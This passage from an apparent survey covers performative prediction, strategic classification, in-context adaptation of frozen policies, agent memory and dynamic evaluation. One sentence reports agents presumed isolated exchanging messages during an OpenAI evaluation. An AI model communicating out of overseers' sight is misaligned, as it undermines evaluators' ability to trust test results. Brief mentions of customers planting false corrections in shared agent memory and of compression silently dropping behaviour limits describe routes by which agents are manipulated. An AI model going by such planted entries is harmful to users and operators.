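- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. With a high γ, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a given change in the data moves the best model less.
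- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. With a high β, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the forecasts above, with the loss ½(z − θ)², both β and γ are 1 and ε is the size of e, so retraining converges when e lies between −1 and 1, though sometimes slowly. With e at 0.5, the forecast comes within 0.1 of the stable point after 8 rounds, but with e at 0.9 it takes 66 rounds, or five and a half years if the model is retrained monthly.

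Perdomo and colleagues also used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and failed to settle when they were large. A method that took only one gradient step per release also settled when adjustments were small, although none of the settings met the condition its theorem requires. Retraining can therefore settle in cases that the theorems do not cover.

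The theorem also assumes that the loss has a single minimum as the model's weights vary, which is not generally true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. This is sensible because people respond to the predictions and never see the weights.

### A road with no stable forecast

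Some populations have no stable forecast. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For instance, 1 could be a traffic jam and 0 an empty road. Drivers avoid the road when an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it when the app predicts a clear run. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and it is completely wrong each time. A forecast frozen at 0.5 is wrong by only 0.5, which is the best any fixed forecast can do.

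The result changes if the developer keeps the old data. If each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts after an initial 0 are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier releases as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

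*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm reaches stability if its average regret shrinks to zero, however the population responds. No single forecast is stable for this road, so only a mixture of models can be. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) defines a mixture as stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the pooled data. Issuing forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50 equally often comes close to meeting this definition, with an average squared error of 0.255 against 0.250 for the best single forecast on the same outcomes. But the road still jams half the time, and the forecasts are no more accurate than the frozen forecast.

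### Applicants who change their features to pass

In *strategic classification*, people change the features a model sees to get a better decision. An applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the benefit of model θ's decision minus the cost of the change. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction, in which the performatively optimal model is the leader's best commitment in a Stackelberg game.

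Suppose a lender wants to lend to people whose credit score is at least 50, and any applicant will add up to 10 points by opening extra accounts if that gets them the loan. The extra accounts don't make anyone more likely to repay. With a cut-off of 50, the lender accepts people whose original scores were as low as 40. With a cut-off of 60, it accepts exactly the people it wanted, and it can leave the cut-off there. But everyone whose original score was between 50 and 60 now has to open accounts to get a loan they already deserved.

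This solution depends on everyone responding in the same way. If only half of the applicants know how to raise their scores, a cut-off of 60 shuts out half of the people between 50 and 60. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) makes a similar criticism of the standard theory, in which stable solutions exist only if every applicant is perfectly strategic.

### The speed of updating decides who leads

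A lender that changes its cut-off once a year gives applicants plenty of time to adapt to it, so the lender leads and the applicants follow. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that this order reverses if the developer updates much faster than the population does. The slower side leads because the faster side has time to find its best response between the slower side's moves.

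Spam filters illustrate both cases. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. If the developer retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers do better to choose messages that will lead to a new filter that favours them. Zrnic and colleagues also cite reports of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

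Both the developer and the population can be better off when the developer follows. In one of their examples, a firm predicts an outcome by multiplying a single feature by a weight θ. Everyone can raise the feature by an amount m, up to 2, without changing the outcome. If the true weight is 1, and leaving out noise that no model can predict, the firm's loss is ½(1 − θ)² + ½m²θ², and each person's predicted outcome rises by mθ.

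If the firm leads, people raise the feature by the full 2 for any positive θ, so the firm's best choice is θ = 0.2. Its loss is 0.40, and people gain 0.4. If the people lead, they know that if they raise the feature by m, the firm will respond with θ = 1/(1 + m²), so raising it too far makes the firm largely ignore it. They choose m = 1, and the firm chooses θ = 0.5. The firm's loss falls to 0.25, and the people gain 0.5.

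This example is less encouraging than it looks, for two reasons. First, the firm's formula has no constant term. If it had one, the firm could subtract any increase that is the same for everybody. Second, the people act as a single player. The ride-hailing drivers succeeded because they coordinated. Without coordination, each person would gain by raising the feature to 2 while the others stopped at 1, because one person among thousands hardly affects the retrained model. If everybody did so, the firm would go back to θ = 0.2.

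Zrnic and colleagues prove for a second model, logistic regression, that neither side does worse when the population leads. In their simulations, both sides often did strictly better, but the order of play made no difference in some settings, such as when people could change their features only a little.

### Measured responses in Kenya and in recruitment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how people respond to a decision rule in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that imitated lending apps that judge credit from phone use. It recorded how participants used their phones, but made weekly payments instead of loans.

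In some weeks, the researchers offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts by about 24.5. The same incentive to call more people during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

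The researchers used these results to build a decision rule that allows for the response. If x is a person's usual behaviour and C is a matrix of the costs of changing it, a rule with weights b shifts that behaviour by about C⁻¹b. They chose the weights to minimise the average of:

[ y − b₀ − b · (x + C⁻¹b) ]²

Here y is the characteristic to be predicted and b₀ is a constant. The rule gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. It fits the original data less well than a standard rule does, but fits better once people respond.

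In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much they told participants about the rule it used. Disclosing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new method. Before any incentives, though, a standard model using twelve phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose on that measure.

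The responses were also less orderly than the formula suggests. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* notes that participants who knew the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those with only opaque access to it often moved in the wrong direction.

People may also respond simply to knowing that an AI system is judging them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advertised the same event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork in two versions, one saying that an AI would assess applicants and the other that a person would. Among 278 applicants, those expecting an AI rated themselves as more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale). The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork, but they found a similar difference among 513 people randomly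 assigned to imagine either an AI or a person assessing them for college.

The applicants were acting on a belief about what AI systems value, regardless of what this one rewarded. If people respond the same way to every model, retraining is easy. In the forecasting example, if deploying any forecast moved the average from 10 to 12, a single retraining would find the new average and nothing further would change.

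### One release, periodic retraining or continuous updating

When people do respond to the particular forecast, a frozen model can be better or worse than a retrained one. The table below again uses the average 10 + eθ and starts from a forecast of 10. For continuous updating, it assumes people respond slowly, so the average moves only a fifth of the way to its new level between updates.

| | Frozen at 10 | Retrained after people have fully responded | Updated continuously while people respond slowly |
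|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | Wrong by 5 | Error shrinks to 0 | Error shrinks to 0 |
| e = 1.2 | Wrong by 12 | Errors of 12, 14.4, 17.3 and rising | Error of 2.4, rising 4% per update |
| e = −1.2 | Wrong by 12 | Errors of the same sizes, alternately too high and too low | Error shrinks to 0 |

When e is 1.2 or −1.2, periodic retraining is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Continuous updating does better when e is −1.2, because the developer corrects the forecast before people have overreacted to it. When e is 1.2, continuous updating tracks the average closely but keeps pushing it upwards, which matters for a quantity such as a house price.

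Frequent updating has drawbacks that the table leaves out. It lets a coordinated population lead, as the ride-hailing drivers did. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, releasing a new model often costs far more than collecting data, so a developer may prefer to learn as much as possible from each release. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) adds that releasing updates too eagerly can shift the data so much that learning does not converge.

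Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should never stop learning, partly because its own actions cause changes. According to work on performative prediction, however, if a population always responds to the same model in the same way, the developer can retrain until the model is stable and then freeze it. The model has to keep learning only if the way the population responds, or something else, keeps changing.

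### Does stronger optimisation undermine itself?

Trivedi and colleagues give a formal version of their claim that people's habits change faster the more a policy exploits them. They call it the *self-undermining property* and define it by:

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

The inequality means that a small change to the policy that raises J_train, its reward on historical data, lowers J_deploy, its reward once others have responded. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens under the following conditions:

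1. Other people or systems play best responses to the policy.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
3. If the others stood still, a policy that did better on historical data would also do better in deployment.
4. Their adaptations reduce the policy's reward.
5. The responses are large enough for this loss to outweigh the direct gain.

The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the last two conditions, which assume that the responses do harm and that the harm exceeds the benefit. How often deployed systems meet those conditions remains an open question.

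The merging game shows how much depends on the size of the response. Suppose a car goes with probability g and otherwise yields, and 95% of other drivers yielded in the historical data. Going earned 0.45 on average, so J_train is 0.45g and training pushes g towards 1. Suppose that the share of drivers who yield then falls to 0.95 − kg. The car's reward in deployment becomes:

J_deploy = 0.45g − 11kg²

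| Drivers who yield to a car that always goes | Reward if g = 0.2 | Reward if g = 0.5 | Reward if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (k = 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 94% (k = 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 98% (k = −0.03) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

With the strong response in the top row, the claim holds once g exceeds about 0.2. More aggressive driving always earns more reward if always going would lower the share of drivers who yield by less than about two percentage points. In the bottom row, drivers learn to make way, as they may for a committed car, and their response increases the reward.

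Trivedi and colleagues accept that responses to weak systems may be small, and expect stronger systems to give people more reason to adapt. That is plausible, but people must also be able to adapt. An applicant who does not know what a lender's model rewards cannot adjust to it well, as the Kenyan experiment suggests. The same experiment supports their expectation in one setting. The standard rules fitted the original data better than the robust rule did, but predicted worse once people responded.

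Even a response that makes a model less accurate can be welcome. A forecast of a severe epidemic may lead a government to take measures that prevent it. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can also improve prediction if it is easier for the people a lender wants to reach than for others. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports that people played a bargaining game more fairly when they believed they were training an AI system. A system trained on those games would learn from fairer behaviour than usual, which may be good for its users even if it misjudges how people normally bargain.

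### Whether better prediction of responses is an answer

A developer who knows how people respond can sometimes skip the retraining. In the forecasting example with e at 0.5, forecasts of 0 and 10 produce averages of 10 and 15. If the response is linear, those two releases are enough to calculate that a forecast of 20 is stable. When e is 1.2, the same method finds the stable forecast of −50, even though retraining moves away from it. The method also avoids an endless regress of people and system modelling each other, because a stable forecast is correct after people have responded to it.

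The Kenyan rule works this way, and it kept most of the accuracy that standard rules lost. The researchers could build it because they first paid people to change their behaviour and measured what happened. *Performative Learning Theory* suggests a cheaper measurement for a navigation app. If m of n sampled drivers changed their route because of the predictions, m/n estimates the share of all drivers who respond. But that estimate applies to the current model, and a very different model might affect other drivers.

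Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two times produces the same data, and the method fails if it does not. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation became worse at finding their way without it. If drivers lose this skill, returning to an earlier model will not restore the earlier data. Trivedi and colleagues also imagine radiologists who learn their work from an AI system's annotations and cannot catch its mistakes. Measurements from the system's first year would not reveal this problem, because the doctors working that year had trained without the system.

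Trivedi and colleagues add an objection that would apply even if the system's predictions were perfect. People in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions and ask for reasons, and a system that only predicts their reactions and plans around them gives them no chance to do either. The objection is mainly about what developers are entitled to do to people, so it does not show that such a system would earn less reward. But performance could also suffer if people who consider the system illegitimate resist it, find ways around it or stop using it.

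## How a system with fixed weights can still adapt

When people change their behaviour, a developer can release a new version of the system. But a fixed policy can also adapt without an update if its input includes enough of what has happened. We can write such a policy as π(a | history), the probability of action a given everything the system has observed so far, including its co-player's moves, its own moves and the rewards. The history keeps growing after the developer freezes the weights, so the policy's behaviour can change with it.

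### One rule for three kinds of co-player

Suppose two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. One of the players, the co-player, always cooperates, always defects, or plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round.

A fixed rule can find out which of the three it has met:

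- Defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2.
- From round 3 on, cooperate if the co-player cooperated in round 1 and defected in round 2. Otherwise defect.

Only tit-for-tat answers the opening defection by cooperating and then defecting. The rule therefore settles into cooperation with tit-for-tat and defects against the other two, which is the best reply to both. The table gives its total over ten rounds, next to three simpler rules:

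| Fixed rule | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player always defects | Co-player plays tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | −10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Always defect | 20 | 0 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | −1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Two-round test | 19 | −1 | 9 | 9.0 |

The test loses the player about a point against each co-player, but it gives the best average score if the three are equally common. Someone who watched a few games might think the player was learning, although its rule is two lines long and never changes.

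### From recurrent networks to in-context learning

A person wrote that rule, but training can also produce one. The idea is fairly old, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) cites a paper from 1999 on online learning with fixed weights. The modern method, *meta-reinforcement learning*, usually trains a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next:

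h(t) = f( h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1), r(t−1); θ )

Here h is the hidden state, o is the latest observation, a and r are the previous action and reward, and θ is the weights. The network chooses its next action from h(t). In each training episode it faces a new task, and training adjusts θ to raise the total reward over whole episodes. An early action that reveals something about the task can increase the reward later in the same episode, so training moves θ towards values that make the network explore and then use what it finds.

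*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the training of the weights the outer loop and the adaptation within an episode the inner loop. The inner loop continues after the weights are frozen. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) describes the weights as encoding a learning algorithm and the network's changing activations as its memory.

The best such policy would update its probabilities as a good statistician would. Suppose the car may be in a courteous city, where 95% of drivers yield at the merge, or in a less courteous one, where 85% do. It starts with even odds and can see what each driver does. Each driver who yields multiplies the odds of the courteous city by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each driver who doesn't yield divides them by 3. Going is better than yielding only if the courteous city is more than 59% likely. Under the best policy,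 the car therefore yields at first and starts going after four drivers in a row have yielded. If the fifth driver doesn't yield, the car goes back to yielding until ten more in a row have yielded.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that meta-reinforcement learning approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Training often falls short of that optimum. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), recurrent meta-learners came close to the best known algorithms on simple tasks, but better performance on complex ones was left to future research. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, training with many partners fell short by settling on a policy that did tolerably with everyone.

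Language models show a similar ability, even though no designer divided their training into episodes. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often continue the pattern. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that can refer back to every entry in its context without having to compress the past into one hidden state.

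### Working out a co-player's strategy

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, applied this to the same prisoner's dilemma, played for 100 rounds. Each policy played half its training games against another policy that was also learning and half against simple co-players. A simple co-player has five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A policy was not told which kind of co-player it faced, so it had to infer this from the moves.

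Their main method trains a recurrent network to predict how a game will continue, and then uses the predictions to choose actions:

1. The network first learns from 200,000 recorded games between simple players. It predicts the next move, observation and reward from the history so far.
2. During a game, it simulates 15 further rounds for each possible action, generating both players' moves. The average reward in these simulations is the action's estimated value, Q(h, a).
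3. The policy then shifts probability towards the better action: π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q(h, a)). Here h is the history, p is the network's prediction of its own next move, and β is 0.01.
4. After 20,000 games, the experimenters train a new network from scratch on all the games so far. They repeat this for 30 phases.

The shift in step 3 is small. If the network gives both actions a probability of 50% and cooperating looks worth 10 points more, the probability of cooperating rises to 52.5%. The next network learns from games played with these adjusted probabilities, so the changes build up. Only step 4 changes the weights, so a deployed copy with frozen weights could carry out steps 2 and 3 indefinitely.

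Policies trained in this mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other. They defected when the experimenters told them at the start who the co-player was, or when they trained only against another learner. A standard reinforcement learning method without the simulated continuations gave the same pattern. This matters because removing the simple co-players from the main method also changed the data in step 1, which could have affected the result by itself.

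It may seem odd that hiding a co-player's identity should promote cooperation. Weis and colleagues explain it through *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best option but keeps most of the benefit. For example, an extorter could cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
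| Only the extorter defected | 50% |
| Only the other player defected | 30% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A player who always defects against this strategy soon scores 0 per round. One who always cooperates averages 0.43, while the extorter averages 1.29. A co-player that adapts toward whatever scores best will therefore come to cooperate.

The experimenters tested the explanation in stages. They first trained a policy against only simple co-players, and it learned to find a good reply to each one within a game. They then froze that policy and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort the frozen policy, taking the larger share of the reward. With the standard method, the extorting policy received a reward of about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two extorting policies then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With the standard method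 this cooperation was unstable, and some runs fell back into mutual defection.

So the cooperation depended on weight updates during training. Adaptation within a game created pressure to cooperate, but the frozen policy could still be exploited when it had only that adaptation to rely on. That policy had trained only with simple co-players, so its defeat does not show how the final policies from the mixed pool would do against a new exploiter. Partway through training, the mixed-pool policies mostly defected once they had identified a simple co-player that did not behave much like tit-for-tat.

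### Learning a partner's habits in the kitchen

In a cooperative game, a partner has no reason to exploit the adaptation, but the policy still has to work out what the partner is doing. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a Coordination Transformer to do this, mainly in Overcooked. They created 36 pairs of policies. One member of each pair had a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and the other had learned a best response to it. The transformer receives a record of up to five episodes played by one of these pairs, along with a separate game state, and learns to predict what the best-responding member would do in that state.

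In use, the record starts empty. After each episode with a new partner, the system adds the latest episode and, once it has five, drops the oldest. Each soup delivered earns 20 points, and these are the average scores with unfamiliar partners across five kitchens:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CooT | 68.8 |
| Training with a varied population (HSP) | 56.2 |
| The same, with weight updates during use | 56.3 |
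| Imitation of the best responses, with memory only within an episode | 52.9 |
| Matching the partner to one from training (PACE) | 36.0 |

The weight updates barely helped, because a few dozen episodes provide little data for gradient learning. CooT's advantage was largest in a crowded kitchen with several recipes, where it scored 46.0 and the next best method scored 30.2. The population-trained policy had a slightly higher average than CooT in two kitchens. CooT earned only 57% of what a best response to each partner would have earned, and its test partners came from the same kind of training process as those it had learned from.

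A test with 36 people also favored CooT. Teams with CooT averaged 63.5 points, against 53.0 for the next best method, and half the participants named it the best partner. Participants rated its adaptivity only slightly higher than that method's, 3.1 against 2.9. When the experimenters switched one artificial partner for another, CooT took one to six episodes to recover.

### Keeping up with a partner who changes

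Adapting over six episodes is slow if a partner changes plans halfway through cooking a soup. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a system designed to follow such changes within an episode. A network learns to summarise recorded behaviour as a short list of numbers from which it can predict a player's next actions. An algorithm then sorts the summaries into clusters, each treated as a type of partner. The main policy trains with partners generated from every cluster and receives the partner's type as an input.

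In use, the system has to estimate the type. It keeps a weight w for each of the K clusters (these weights are beliefs about the partner, not the network's weights) and updates them after every action the partner takes:

1. Multiply each w by p^η, where p is the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's actual action and η sets the speed of updating.
2. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
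3. Replace each w with (1 − α)w + α/K.

With η at 1, the first two steps are Bayes' rule. The third gives every cluster back a small share of the probability. Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, and each gives its own typical actions a probability of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. If the system uses only Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are about a trillion to one after 20 typical A actions. If the partner then switches to B, it takes another 20 actions to bring the odds back to even. With the third step included and α at 0.05, B leads after three.

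Li and colleagues switched partners in the middle of an episode and found that a version of TALENTS without the third step kept acting on its estimate of the old partner and scored lower in the second half. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners in four kitchens, TALENTS averaged 431 points, compared with 323 for a method that also generated partners but did not sort them into types, and 195 for a policy trained on the original population. In games with 119 recruited participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two methods.

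The policy trained on the original population did better than TALENTS in one kitchen, where the layout forces a strict division of work. A fuller account, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), suggests that many of the generated partners were too unhelpful there for TALENTS to get much reward in training. It also claims that, with a new partner, the system should do no worse than the best response to the most similar known type. The theorem behind this claim bounds the error in predicting the partner's actions, but a small error can still greatly reduce the reward if it concerns the one action that decides whether a soup gets made.

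### Memory that outlasts the conversation

A language model can also adapt from one conversation to the next through external memory, such as the notes Claude uses to remember a user. To improve at a job, the system writes a note after each task, then searches its notes before a later task and adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a memory made by the company they work for, on simulated customer service for a bank. During a conversation, the model can search the memory but cannot add to it. Afterwards, the model learns whether it succeeded and writes one rule for what to do in a certain situation. When a customer reports a stolen card, for instance, the rule might be to block it before ordering a replacement. In one version of the test, the model also receives the correct actions after a failure.

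Each model attempted 97 tasks four times. Even without the memory, it could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | not tested |
| Memory, also given the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading a memory built by the other model | 28.9% | 31.4% |

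The gains came almost entirely from meeting the same task again. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Late in the first round, the memory held rules from most of the other tasks, but first attempts still went about as well as they did without the memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. The simulated customer phrased things differently each time and a second model could use the rules, so the memory held more than exact answers. But the experiment shows much more about recurring problems than about new ones. Each condition was also run only once.

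*Memento-Skills* (2026) stores larger units called skills, which are folders of instructions and program code. It writes the resulting policy as:

π(a | s, m) = Σ μ(c | s, m) · p(a | s, c), summed over the skills c in the memory m

Here μ is the probability of retrieving skill c in situation s, and p describes what the frozen language model does once it has that skill. When a task fails, the system finds the skill most responsible and either rewrites it or creates a new one. It then runs an automatically generated test and undoes the change if the test fails.

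With Gemini 3.1 Flash, this raised the score on unseen questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, from 52.3% to 66.0%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in eight subject areas, rose from 17.9% to 38.7%. The lower scores are from a comparison system that also retrieved skills but could not improve them. Skills carried over well between exam questions in the same subject. GAIA's questions have little in common, and most of the skills learned on GAIA were never used on its test questions, so its 13.7-point gain, about nine questions out of 65, is harder to interpret.

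### Which changes each method handles

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B. Two keep the weights fixed and rewrite the model's instructions. One of these evolves a prompt by trial and error, and the other keeps editing a playbook of advice. Four other methods, including reinforcement learning and *self-distillation*, update all the weights. In self-distillation, each new version of the model also learns to imitate the previous one.

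| What changes | Rewriting the instructions | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next task | Self-distillation kept its gains |
| Particular facts | Largest gains on changed facts, but more errors on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning gained less and did less damage |
| A weak trend in noisy data | Poor results on later years | Self-distillation improved on later years, while reinforcement learning got worse |
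| The state of an app after the agent's own actions | More tasks completed | More tasks completed |

The tests of changed facts used monthly copies of Wikipedia. Prompt evolution scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. It did better at predicting share prices from company reports, where its accuracy on future years rose to about 62% after training on 2015 to 2020. Retaining earlier learning helps when the signal is weak and slow, but hurts when a fact has been replaced.

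On tasks that required three actions in a row in a simulated Gmail, the playbook raised a larger model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model on records of a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the small model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. These figures come from different models and sources of experience, so they do not show which method is better.

Forgetting can therefore occur without any weight updates. The evolved prompt lost its financial skills because the biology stage rewrote it. A developer could avoid this by keeping both prompts and choosing between them, or by storing advice as separate entries, as Spark does. The comparison did not include a searchable memory of that kind. It also had no co-player who responds to the model, so its results apply more safely to changing facts and tasks than to changing people.

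### When adaptation goes wrong

The two-round test at the start of this section fails against a fourth kind of player, *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Its first two moves match tit-for-tat's, so the rule cooperates for the remaining eight rounds and finishes with a score of −7. TALENTS has a similar limit, since it generalises only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

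An opponent who knows the rule can do the same on purpose. By cooperating once and then defecting, it earns 17 in ten rounds, while a player who always defects could not have lost anything to it. The rule's ability to respond to different co-players also lets a co-player choose the response. Because the rule is frozen, an opponent can practise against it, as the attackers of KataGo and the extorting policies in Weis and colleagues' experiment did.

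The rule can limit the loss if it also defects for the rest of the game whenever its total is 0 or less at the end of round 3 or any later round. It then finishes with 0 against grim trigger, and its results against the three original co-players stay the same. A patient exploiter could still avoid triggering this safeguard by cooperating just often enough to keep the rule's total above 0.

More history does not always help. CooT's performance improved as its record grew to five episodes and then declined, even though its developers had trained it to rely on recent episodes. They blame outdated episodes, since a partner's early behaviour may be a poor guide to its current behaviour. Summarising old material saves space but can lose information. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compressing a model's context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some limits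 on the model's behaviour.

Entries in a memory can also mislead. When Mistral Large learned from corrections, it repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone. Tablan and colleagues think a rule general enough to be useful elsewhere will sometimes give the wrong answer in a situation that only looks similar. The feedback in their experiment was always right. In a real bank, a mistaken correction could affect every agent that shares the memory, and a customer might deliberately supply a false one. Spark has filters against malicious and low-value entries, but the experiment did not test them with false feedback.

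### Whether the old test results still apply

If the memory counts as part of the input, a system with a growing memory is formally still the same model, and only its inputs change. But the results of testing it with an empty memory can still be misleading. With identical weights, Mistral Large succeeded more than four times as often with Claude Sonnet 5's notes as without any. If the task had been dangerous, a test without the notes would have badly underestimated the risk.

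How much this matters depends on how long the system keeps its history. CooT never reads more than five past episodes, so an evaluator can test it on many histories of that length. The library in Memento-Skills grew from 5 skills to 235 during the exam questions, so nobody could have tested it beforehand with the skills it later added. Its automatic check covers one changed skill at a time and may miss a problem that appears only when the system retrieves a different skill than before.

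It therefore makes sense to treat the weights and a saved copy of the memory together as one version. A large change to the memory calls for new tests, just as a weight update does. Mistakes are easier to trace in the memory than in the weights, because people can read the entries. A developer can also freeze the memory, as Tablan and colleagues did when they let each model read the other's notes. Test results for that copy then stay valid as long as people use the system in similar ways, but the system no longer learns anything that lasts beyond a conversation.

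## Language-model agents among people and other agents

A saved copy of the weights and memory gives testers a stable system, but they still have to decide which people and other agents it will deal with. This choice matters most for *language-model agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. Their work often depends on customers, sellers and other agents that their developers do not control.

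### Tests in which the co-players respond

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of interactions the system goes through and μ is the rule that scores its behaviour. In a *static evaluation*, D does not depend on the policy π under test. In a *dynamic evaluation*, D depends on π and is written D_π, because the co-players change their own policies in response to what π does.

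Many tests of language-model agents fall between a static test, such as replaying 1,000 recorded merges to a car, and a dynamic one, such as a month of driving among people who learn from meeting the car. In these tests, another program answers the agent, so each conversation depends on what the agent writes, but that program's policy stays the same however often the agent takes advantage of it. Such a test is not dynamic under Trivedi and colleagues' definition.

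The designer of a dynamic test has to choose co-players who resemble the people or systems the agent will meet in use, and needs evidence that they do. The designer also has to decide how the co-players adapt, including what they observe, how quickly they change, and how far they try to work out what the agent expects of them. Random changes are not enough, because real co-players adapt in ways that serve their own interests.

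Scores are harder to compare in a dynamic test. In the merging game, going earns −0.65 if 85% of other drivers yield and 0.78 if 98% do. If drivers gradually learn to make way for a car that always goes, its scores in the first and tenth weeks could differ by more than a point, so the designer has to say which counts. A more cautious car would finish the same test among drivers with different habits. For a fair comparison, both cars need to start with similar drivers who adapt by the same rule for the same length of time, and the designer has to repeat the test often enough to average out chance. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing method meets all their requirements.

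Designers can also be wrong about who is present. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents presumed to be isolated had exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation.

An agent may fail with unfamiliar co-players because its weights cannot change, because its training left such co-players out, or because the model is not capable enough. To test whether frozen weights are the cause, researchers would have to compare the agent with a copy whose weights keep updating during the test. None of the studies below did this. They provide more evidence about training and capability, but a newer model usually differs from an older one in both, so an improvement does not show which one caused it.

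### Software that plays the customer

A customer-service agent has to ask questions, so a test of it needs a customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays the customer. It receives written instructions, such as to return a delivered order, and talks to the agent. The agent can look up and change records in a simulated database, and a program then checks whether the final state of the database is correct. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

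Some developers now train agents with simulated users as well. *UserProxyBench* (2026) cites the example of MUA-RL, which places a simulated user inside the reinforcement learning loop. Any difference between the simulated user and real people can then affect what the agent learns.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks. They compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers, and kept the agent the same. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated:

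Similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

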